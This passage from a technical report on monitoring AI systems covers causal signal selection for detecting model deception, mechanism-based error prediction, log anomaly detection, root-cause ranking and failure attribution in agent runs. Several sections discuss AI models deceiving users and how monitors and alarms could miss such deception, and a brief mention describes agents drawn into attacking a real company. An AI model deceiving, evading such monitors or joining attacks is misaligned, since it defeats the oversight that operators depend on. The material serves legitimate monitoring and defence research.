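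If each test has a 5% error rate, the chance that the method returns any variable that isn't a cause is at most 5%, however many sets it tests. Only the test of the complete set of causes has to be right, because the result can contain only causes as long as that set passes. In simulations of 100 kinds of system, Peters and colleagues found that the method's error rate stayed within this limit, while those of the other methods reached 40% or more. But the method is cautious, and it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100 cases, compared with 54 for a rival that assumes non-normal noise.

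### What counts as an environment

The environments may change the signals, but they must not change the process that turns the causes into the behaviour. Different sources of input can satisfy this condition, because the model's weights stay fixed and its later layers perform the same computation on any activation. But a short list of signals omits most of the activation, and whatever it omits becomes part of the noise. If one source has longer prompts, and length makes deception more likely through a signal not on the list, the noise will differ between sources and the true causes may fail the test.

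Retraining the model usually violates the condition, because it changes the weights that produce the behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning halves the effect of C, so that Y = 0.5C + ε. The weight on C is then 1 for the old model and 0.5 for the new one, so the test rejects the set containing only C. Often every other set fails too, and the method returns nothing. Sometimes a wrong set passes, but Peters and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the result will probably still contain only direct or indirect causes.

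They also describe a version that tolerates a few environments in which the mechanism has changed, even if nobody knows which ones. A set passes if it is stable across all the others. This could help an operator who has many sources of input and suspects that one is unusual. It doesn't help when comparing two versions of a model, because every set passes if either version may be the exception.

Researchers can also violate the condition by choosing runs according to their outcome. They often balance each dataset so that half its runs are anomalous, which changes the relation between the signals and the behaviour. Balancing also makes the behaviour equally frequent in every dataset, which causes another problem.

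### Why the method often returns nothing

If the behaviour has the same distribution in every environment, the empty set passes. It shares no signals with any other set, so the method returns nothing. In the example, this would happen if the second environment changed only the link between conflict and topic and left the variance of C at 1. The environments therefore have to differ in something that affects how often or how strongly the behaviour occurs, so collecting conversations on new topics is not enough. Having too few anomalous runs has a similar effect, because it weakens the tests and they fail to reject wrong sets.

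Correlated signals make an empty result more likely. If the monitor also included a near-copy of C, which can easily happen with SAE features, the set containing only C and the set containing only the copy could both pass. These sets share no signal, so the method would return neither C nor the copy.

The number of sets to test is also a problem. Twenty signals form about a million sets, and 16,000 features form about 10^4,816. Assuming that at most three of those features are causes still leaves about 680 billion sets. To reduce the number in their analysis of 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues used an ordinary prediction method to pick ten candidates for each target gene, then tested the 176 sets of up to three candidates.

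Preselection raises the limit on the error rate from 5% to 10%, and the 10% limit holds only if the shortlist contains all the causes at least 95% of the time. That condition is doubtful for AI signals, because the best predictors are often not causes.

The method is more practical with a few well-chosen variables. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) extends it to other kinds of outcome, including patients' survival times. In the survival data, the full set of predictors was not stable across patients with different numbers of other illnesses, and age and cancer were the only predictors included in every set that passed the stability test.

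*Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out that such a result is hard to check with the data that produced it. Researchers who can run the model can check it better by ablating the selected signals and measuring the effect. Invariant causal prediction is therefore most useful for listing candidate signals from recorded runs, or when nobody can run the model any more.

### Testing causal signals on new inputs

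Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, approached the question from the other direction. They first used interventions to find signals that cause a model's answers, then tested whether these signals predicted errors on new kinds of input. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks:

- finding the name that appears only once in a sentence;
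- deciding whether a price falls within a range;
- naming the country a city is in;
- answering multiple-choice questions;
- obeying an instruction to show no knowledge of the Harry Potter books.

For each task, the researchers began with a simple account of how the model solves it, taken from earlier work. In the first task, the model works out whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence, then writes that name. To find where it stores this position, they trained a small set of directions by patching:

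h + RRᵀ(h′ − h),

where h and h′ are activations from two runs and the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length one. This is the earlier formula for patching one direction, extended to several. Training adjusts R until copying the position from one run into another changes the answer as the account predicts.

Counterfactual simulation uses these directions to check a new answer. Suppose the model answers a new prompt with the first name. The researcher copies the position from this run into ten runs that the model got right. If the model computed the position cleanly, each of the ten should now give the first name in its own sentence. The score is the fraction that do, so nine out of ten gives 0.9. A low score suggests that the new answer is wrong.

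Value probing needs no extra runs of the model. A linear classifier predicts the position from the same directions, and the score is the probability it assigns to the more likely value. A probability of 0.98 suggests a correct answer, while 0.55 suggests an error.

Both methods learn only from correct answers, which is useful when failures are rare. However, the researchers chose settings, such as which layer to use, on validation data in which half the answers were wrong.

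They compared these methods with the model's confidence in its output and with ordinary probes trained on right and wrong answers. They then changed each task's inputs in two ways, both of which made the model less accurate. The table gives the AUROC for one change per task. The confidence column shows the best of four versions.

| Task and change | Ordinary probe, original inputs | Ordinary probe, changed inputs | Simulation, original inputs | Simulation, changed inputs | Value probing, changed inputs | Confidence, changed inputs |
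|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, now Chinese | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.611 | 0.767 |
| Prices, in another currency | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.777 | 0.631 |
| Countries, with examples from Suriname | 0.895 | 0.858 | 0.908 | 0.931 | 0.652 | 0.739 |
| Multiple choice, with a misleading option | 0.804 | 0.694 | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.774 | 0.770 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.940 | 0.648 | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.649 | 0.739 |

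Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and it improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Ordinary probes often did as well or better on the original inputs, so a developer who tested only on those inputs might have chosen the less stable method.

The results are weaker evidence that causal signals are themselves stable. Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the causal signals. This raised the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.806 for Chinese names but made almost no difference for the changed multiple-choice and Harry Potter prompts. Value probing, which also reads the causal signals, usually did worse than simulation. Part of simulation's advantage therefore comes from testing whether the signal still produces the right effect.

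The results also depend on how researchers read the answers. When they scored the probabilities of the first output tokens instead of extracting the answer, simulation's AUROC for prices in another currency fell from 0.856 to 0.624, no better than the baselines.

### The same methods on code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applied both methods to programming. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged them with a single "Yes" or "No". The researchers found six directions that controlled this verdict and used those directions to predict whether the verdict was right. They trained the predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on the others. The table gives the average AUROC.

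| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the verdict | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen, the causal methods were clearly more stable than the ordinary probe. Random sets of six directions scored 0.48–0.61 on new languages, compared with 0.70–0.75 for the learned ones, so the particular directions mattered. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

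Value probing transferred less well to a different benchmark. When the researchers trained it on Qwen's solutions to competition problems and tested it on practical programming tasks, its AUROC fell from 0.740 to 0.485, below the 0.552 for plain confidence. The causal methods also had no advantage in predicting whether the program itself was correct.

In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the six directions from one run to another produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. But on new languages, those directions predicted whether the verdict was correct no better than random directions did. A signal can therefore determine whether the model outputs "Yes" without indicating whether "Yes" is correct. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that some signals in early layers strongly affected the answer but hardly predicted errors, probably because the model computes them equally well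 whether or not it later makes a mistake.

### How far this is from anomalous behaviour

Huang and colleagues used tasks with a correct answer and a mechanism researchers already understood at least partly. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model decides to deceive a user. Huang and colleagues also chose input changes that didn't alter the correct way to solve each task, so their tests largely satisfied the main condition of invariant causal prediction by design.

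In most of these tasks, the model tries to do the right thing and fails, so checking that the normal mechanism is working can expose the error. But a model that deceives competently may use the same mechanisms for recalling facts and following instructions as an honest one, so this check could miss it. The Harry Potter task is the closest to a safety problem, because the model breaks an instruction to withhold information. When the researchers reworded the prompt, simulation's AUROC fell to 0.772, which would be poor for an alarm if such failures were rare.

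### Stable signals that are not causes

*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this question on 16 prediction tasks outside AI monitoring, in areas such as health, employment and education. It compared models that used only likely causes of the outcome with models that used every available variable. The models with every variable were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the original domain and in new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy as the others when the domain changed.

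*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) offers an explanation. Many variables that were not causes had a stable relation to the outcome, so leaving them out discarded useful information. Several of the supposed causes had an unstable relation to it, so the conditions under which causal predictors should be stable did not hold. This explanation is consistent with the theory, but operators can't assume that those conditions hold for their own systems.

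*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) also describes a trade-off between understanding and prediction. A classifier that selected variables by their stability found more of the known causes than its ordinary version on four of six real datasets. However, using only causes tends to reduce accuracy.

In the invented example, a by-product of deception can keep predicting it after the original cause stops doing so. Suppose expected reward, measured by a signal D with variance 1, replaces conflicting instructions as the cause of deception in the next version of the model. Then Y = D + ε, and C's correlation with deception falls from 0.71 in the first environment to zero. Signal B still responds to deceptive text, so its correlation stays at 0.82. Real models can also switch to a different mechanism for the same behaviour, as in the BLOCK-EM experiments.

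Changing the inputs can also alter a signal's causal effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablates SAE features in a task where the model must find the right name, then repeats the ablations with new places and objects in the prompts. The effects held up on average, but some grew and others weakened.

### What each use requires

An alarm needs a signal that still ranks cases well on current inputs and the current model, and a threshold that still gives an acceptable false-positive rate. An operator can measure both without knowing what causes the behaviour. Developers can also test signals for stability directly and choose the more stable ones. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, most layers predicted wrong answers about equally well on familiar data, but the middle layers held up better on unfamiliar tasks than the early and final ones. Causal evidence is still a reason to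 try a signal, particularly when the developer has no data resembling future inputs. A signal that is a by-product rather than a cause may appear only after the model has begun to misbehave.

Someone diagnosing an incident needs to know what produced the behaviour in that run. A signal such as B would flag the run correctly but direct the investigation to a consequence of the deception. To find the cause, the investigator has to intervene, for example by patching in activations from a similar run without the behaviour. A signal found this way need not predict anything in other runs, since an incident can have an unusual cause.

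To correct a behaviour, an operator needs an intervention that reduces it across the inputs the system receives, without damaging ordinary answers. The signal it acts on doesn't have to be the original cause, as with the Gemma 2 feature for polite uncertainty, or a good predictor. But the intervention's effect has to be stable, and testing an alarm can't establish that. If the operator in the example had been suppressing C to prevent deception, the new model would still deceive, although an alarm based on B would still work. This is another reason to repeat the ablation check after every update, even if every probe's AUROC is unchanged.

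## Logs and traces: finding what went wrong in a running system

An ablation check tests signals inside a model, but much of what goes wrong in a running AI system happens outside it. For example, a search tool returns an empty page, a server runs out of memory, or one agent passes another the wrong file. Evidence of these failures is in logs and traces. Logs record tool calls, messages between agents, errors, response times and resource use. Traces link the records of one request or task from step to step. Most methods for analysing these records come from engineers' work on ordinary software.

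### From log lines to signals

A program usually writes a log line by filling in a fixed template. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the template "Started service %s on port %d", which produces the line "Started service A on port 80". A parser recovers the templates from the lines and stores each line as a template plus its values, here A and 80. Unlike the free text that agents write to one another, an agent's tool calls already have this structure, because the tool's name acts as the template and its arguments as the values.

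An operator can count how often each template occurs in a session. If a normal coding run opens four files, edits four and runs the tests twice, its counts are (4, 4, 2), and a run with the counts (4, 4, 0) has skipped the tests. The outlier scores for activations would also work on these counts. But counts ignore order, so a run that tests before editing has the same counts as one that tests afterwards. Sequence models can distinguish the two, though they may miss a run in which the agent takes the usual steps but opens a password file instead of a source file. *MoniLog* (2023) calls such cases quantitative anomalies, and DeepLog has a second network to detect them from the logged values.

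### Unlikely next events

DeepLog's main network is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence one item at a time. It learns from normal logs to predict the next template from the previous few, much as a language model predicts the next token. *LogGPT* (2023) explains that DeepLog ranks all templates by predicted probability and treats an event as normal if its template is among the top K. *ClusterLog* (2023) uses ten previous events and a K of 9.

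Suppose an agent has just opened and edited a file. The network gives a probability of 0.6 to running the tests, 0.25 to another edit, 0.1 to opening another file and 0.01 to a network request, with the rest spread over less likely events. A network request then counts as an anomaly if K is 3 but not if K is 4, although its probability is the same.

Longer runs cause more false alarms, just as longer prompts do for probes that use the highest token score. If one in 1,000 normal events falls outside the top K predictions, about 63% of normal runs with 1,000 events contain at least one such event. LogGPT describes a rule that flags a sequence only after several such events.

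A neural network may be unnecessary for this. *Pinpointing Anomaly Events in Logs from Stability Testing* (Mäntylä and Varela, 2022) compares an LSTM with an n-gram model, which counts what followed the same few events in the training data. On logs from Android tests, the LSTM predicted the next event with an accuracy of 0.865, against 0.848 for the n-gram model. On logs from the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), a standard test set, the n-gram model was slightly more accurate, at 0.904 against 0.900. These figures measure event prediction rather than anomaly detection, but they make the n-gram model a sensible baseline.

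### How the test data are split

Published scores for log detectors depend heavily on how researchers divide the data. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023) points out that a random split can let a detector learn from later logs to predict earlier ones, which no deployed detector can do.

Repetition also makes the test too easy. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that most HDFS sessions repeat one of a few patterns of counts, so a random split puts the same patterns in both the training and test data, and a detector could do well by memorising them. The study therefore also tests a split that puts all sessions with identical counts in the same set. For BGL, a set of supercomputer logs, it trains detectors on earlier logs and tests them on later ones, without updating the parser after the cutoff. The comparison between detectors changed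 with the split.

An earlier evaluation, *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022), tested DeepLog and four other models on four datasets. It found that the choice of training data and the characteristics of the dataset strongly affected the results, and concluded that the problem had not been solved. Records of AI agents probably need the same precautions. Developers often run an agent on the same task many times, so splitting training and test data by run may not be enough.

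### When a release changes the logs

If a new release replaces "Started service A on port 80" with "Service A now listening on port 80", a detector that knows only the old template will treat every start as an anomaly, even though the event is the same. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Robust Log-Based Anomaly Detection on Unstable Log Data*. Existing detectors assumed a known and stable set of events, but Zhang and colleagues found that real logs often contain new ones, because developers rewrite log messages and parsers make mistakes.

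Their detector, LogRobust, converts the words of each template into a vector, so that messages with similar meanings have similar vectors. A neural network then classifies the sequence of vectors. The researchers report accurate results on logs from Hadoop and from a Microsoft service. The approach depends on the vectors distinguishing messages that share words but differ in meaning, such as "backup succeeded" and "backup failed".

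Later tests show that detectors still lose accuracy when logs change. *OneLog* (2021) simulated changes by duplicating, removing and shuffling events, and models trained on a single project became much less accurate. These edits don't change the wording of events, so they test only part of the problem. *EvLog* (2023) used logs from real software versions. Its detector, designed to work on later versions without retraining, had an average F1 of 0.955 within a version and 0.847 across versions.

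Another remedy is to keep training the detector. *LogOnline* describes one that continually learns normal patterns from new logs without labels. But, as with the July message board, it may learn to treat persistent misbehaviour as normal.

Updating an AI model can change the logs even if nobody edits a log message, because the new model may call its tools in a different order. An operator can check for this as with a frozen probe, by running stored ordinary tasks through the new version and counting the alarms.

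### Causes in service metrics

A detector may show that something is wrong without showing where it began. An AI product typically runs as several connected services, such as a web front end, a document search and a model server. When one slows down, the services that wait for it slow down too, and alarms go off in many places. Root-cause analysis ranks the services, or their metrics, by how likely they are to have started the failure.

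Many methods first learn a causal graph from the metrics' time series. An arrow from A to B means that A affects B directly. One common approach links every pair of metrics, then removes a link if the two are uncorrelated once other metrics are held fixed. For three metrics, the remaining correlation between A and C at a fixed B is

(r_AC − r_AB r_BC) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²)),

where r_AC is the ordinary correlation between A and C, and so on. Suppose database load (A) slows queries (B), which slow the website (C), with r_AB = 0.8, r_BC = 0.5 and r_AC = 0.4. The numerator is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so the method removes the link between A and C.

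These correlations don't show which way the arrows point, because a chain from C to A would produce the same pattern. An arrow from A to B is more plausible if earlier values of A and B together predict B better than earlier values of B alone. But this test can fail if the services react faster than the monitoring system samples them, or if something unrecorded, such as a surge in traffic, affects both.

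Methods then use the graph to find the origin of the failure. CausalRCA ranks metrics with PageRank, the algorithm that scores web pages by their links. CIRCA looks for a metric whose usual relation to its direct causes has changed. If the website normally takes twice as long as a query, and both times double, that relation still holds, so the query is the more likely origin. Invariant causal prediction, by contrast, looks for relations that stay the same.

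Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *RCAEval*, a benchmark for such methods. They injected 11 types of fault, including overloaded processors, lost network packets and programming errors, into three demonstration applications and recorded 735 failures. If each failure has one true cause, AC@k is the share of failures for which that cause is among a method's top k candidates. Avg@5 is the average of AC@1 to AC@5. For example, if a method ranks the true causes of four failures 1st, 2nd, 4th and 7th, AC@1 to AC@5 are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, and Avg@5 is 0.55. A random ranking would have an Avg@5 of 0.25 in a system of 12 services but only 0.05 in one of 64.

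Pham and colleagues' first tests used a ticket-booking application with 64 services. Using metrics alone, the causal methods CIRCA, CausalRCA and RCD scored 0.46, 0.43 and 0.13 on Avg@5. Adding logs and traces raised RCD's score to 0.54 but lowered CIRCA's to 0.13. TraceRCA, which doesn't learn a causal graph, scored 0.77. It used request traces that record which service called which, so its lead may be due to better data.

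Simple methods also did well in a broader test. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, ran 16 methods on 778 failures from RCAEval and two other benchmarks. The methods included simple rules, such as choosing the metric that had moved the most standard deviations from its normal mean. On RCAEval's first dataset, BARO, which Pham and colleagues class as non-causal, was the most accurate method for two applications, and a threshold rule was the most accurate for the third. On PetShop, another of the benchmarks, a baseline supplied with it came first in all four scenarios.

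The way researchers create the failures may partly explain this. Overloading a service's processor raises that service's processor use, so the largest change is often close to the cause. A rule that picks the largest change would have more trouble finding a small configuration error with large effects elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues also found that causal methods could fail without an error message. With a newer version of one software library, CausalRCA returned the metrics in the order of the input columns in all 30 test cases. A duplicated column heading caused the same failure in CIRCA in 49 cases. The researchers fixed both problems before comparing the methods.

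An average over several applications can also be misleading. In 15 comparisons between published methods, one method's average lead over the other was larger than the variation in that lead between applications, and in 14 of these it led on every application. In eight other comparisons, the average lead was smaller than the variation, and in six of these the other method did better on at least one application. An operator should therefore test a method on the system it will monitor.

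### Which step made an agent fail

A conventional program often stops where it fails, but an AI agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes. An early mistake may have no visible effect until many steps later. Failure attribution is the task of identifying which agent and which step caused the failure.

Who&When, a benchmark introduced in 2025, defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Suppose a research agent copies the wrong year at step 4, a coding agent uses it at step 6, and the system gives a wrong answer at step 9. Step 4 is the decisive error if copying the correct year would have led to the right answer.

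In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find the failing step in Who&When transcripts. The short transcripts average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Correct agent, short | Correct step, short | Correct agent, long | Correct step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
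| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Picking a step at random would be right roughly 11% of the time on the short transcripts and 3% on the long ones. The models do much better, but they still usually choose the wrong step on long transcripts. The test sets contain only 63 short and 28 long transcripts, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the long ones is a single transcript.

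Incomplete records make the task harder. Who&When records what agents wrote but not everything they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 220 failures with full inputs, outputs and system settings. With outputs alone, their best method for reading transcripts found the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. Full records raised these figures to 66% and 30%. Letting the method re-run the system from suspected steps raised them slightly, to 67% and 33%.

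These results assume the investigator knows the correct answer to the task. Without it, the method that could re-run the system found the right step in 28% of cases. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) withholds the answer by default because operators often lack it. Early errors were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, where one agent directs several specialists, step accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third.

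The two benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. Chen and colleagues look for the step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact at step 3 and a fact-checking agent misses it at step 5, they blame step 5. The answer would be step 3 under Who&When's definition. Someone would start with step 3 to prevent the error, or with step 5 to improve the safeguards.

A model's activations can help locate failures in these logs. Zheng and colleagues gave the transcripts to small models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained linear probes on their activations at the end of each step. The probes found the failing step in 37–48% of short transcripts and 18–29% of long ones. When the researchers asked the same models directly, using the best prompt for each, the models found it in 11–24% of short transcripts and 4–18% of long ones. The researchers conclude that the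 activations contain information missing from the models' answers. But only the probes were trained on labelled failures. A classifier given only each step's position and the agent's name would show how much of the probes' advantage comes from patterns in where failures occur. The activations also come from a model reviewing the transcript rather than from the agent that failed, so the probes don't show what caused the agent's mistake.

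### Replaying a corrected run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label based on reading a transcript can't separate a cause of failure from something that accompanies it. In a collection of attacks on AI agents, 84.9% of the attacks that led to unsafe behaviour had reached the agent through a service's response. That figure doesn't show that service responses are more dangerous, because 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so there was no clear difference between service responses and other routes.

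Replaying a corrected run is an intervention, like patching an activation. The investigator restores the system to the moment before a suspected error, corrects the error and lets the agents continue. *DoVer* (2025) uses this method to test explanations of failures instead of relying on the log alone. The method requires a system that can save and restore its state, and *DoVer* reports that adding this ability took considerable engineering work.

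Language models usually choose their words at random from a probability distribution, so a second attempt may succeed without any correction. Suppose unchanged continuations succeed 30% of the time and correcting a particular step makes no difference. A single run with that step corrected still has a 30% chance of succeeding and making the step look decisive. If an investigator tests ten such steps, correcting each in a single run, there is a 97% chance that at least one will look decisive.

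The remedy is to continue the run many times from the same point, with and without the correction, and compare the success rates. If 70% of 20 corrected runs succeed and 30% of 20 uncorrected runs do, the difference is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) similarly regenerates a step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that its tests cover only two artificial systems. Randomness also makes a decisive error harder to define. A correction may raise the chance of success without guaranteeing it, so an investigator has to decide how large an increase counts.

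Restoring the system exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the random number sequence, so the copies had different tool failures from the original. Saving that position removed every difference. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final score never changed, so it doesn't show how often this problem would lead to a wrong explanation.

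An investigator must also decide what to restore. If an agent deleted a file by mistake, removing the deletion from its transcript doesn't bring the file back, so the test measures how the agent behaves with a misleading history. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the investigator has to restart from a point before the deletion. Damage to the environment can greatly affect performance. In one study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each attempt started from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier attempts.

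Researchers can also create failures whose cause they know. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the start of a successful run exactly, inserts one error and lets the run fail. This produced 12,326 labelled failures. As with planted backdoors, the inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

### Testing logs and activations for causes

Logs and activations record different parts of the same event. Logs cover the tools, servers and other agents, and people can read them directly. Activations show what the model computed at each token, including information it never wrote down, but they don't show a server failure unless the model received some sign of it.

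Changing a log entry after the event usually has no effect on the system, so the investigator has to change the event itself. An agent's transcript is an exception. The agent reads its earlier messages before each step, so editing them tests whether they influenced what it did next. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, researchers moved a wrong claim, word for word, from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

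Editing a logged message and replaying the run doesn't require access to the weights, and it uses inputs that the system could plausibly receive. It can show that the message mattered, but not which internal signal carried its effect. Activation patching can locate that signal. It is also easier to repeat, because the investigator can hold the text fixed and compare the model's next-token probabilities before sampling adds randomness. Patching is the easier test for a single decision in an open model, but replaying from the logs is usually more practical for a failure that develops over many steps or involves several agents.

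An investigator could combine the two methods in a case like the July incident. They could restore an agent to the moment before it read the message board, then run it forward many times with and without the messages, to test whether the messages drew it into the attack. If they did, patching activations between the two versions could show where in the model the messages took effect. The reruns would need simulated targets to avoid attacking a real company again.
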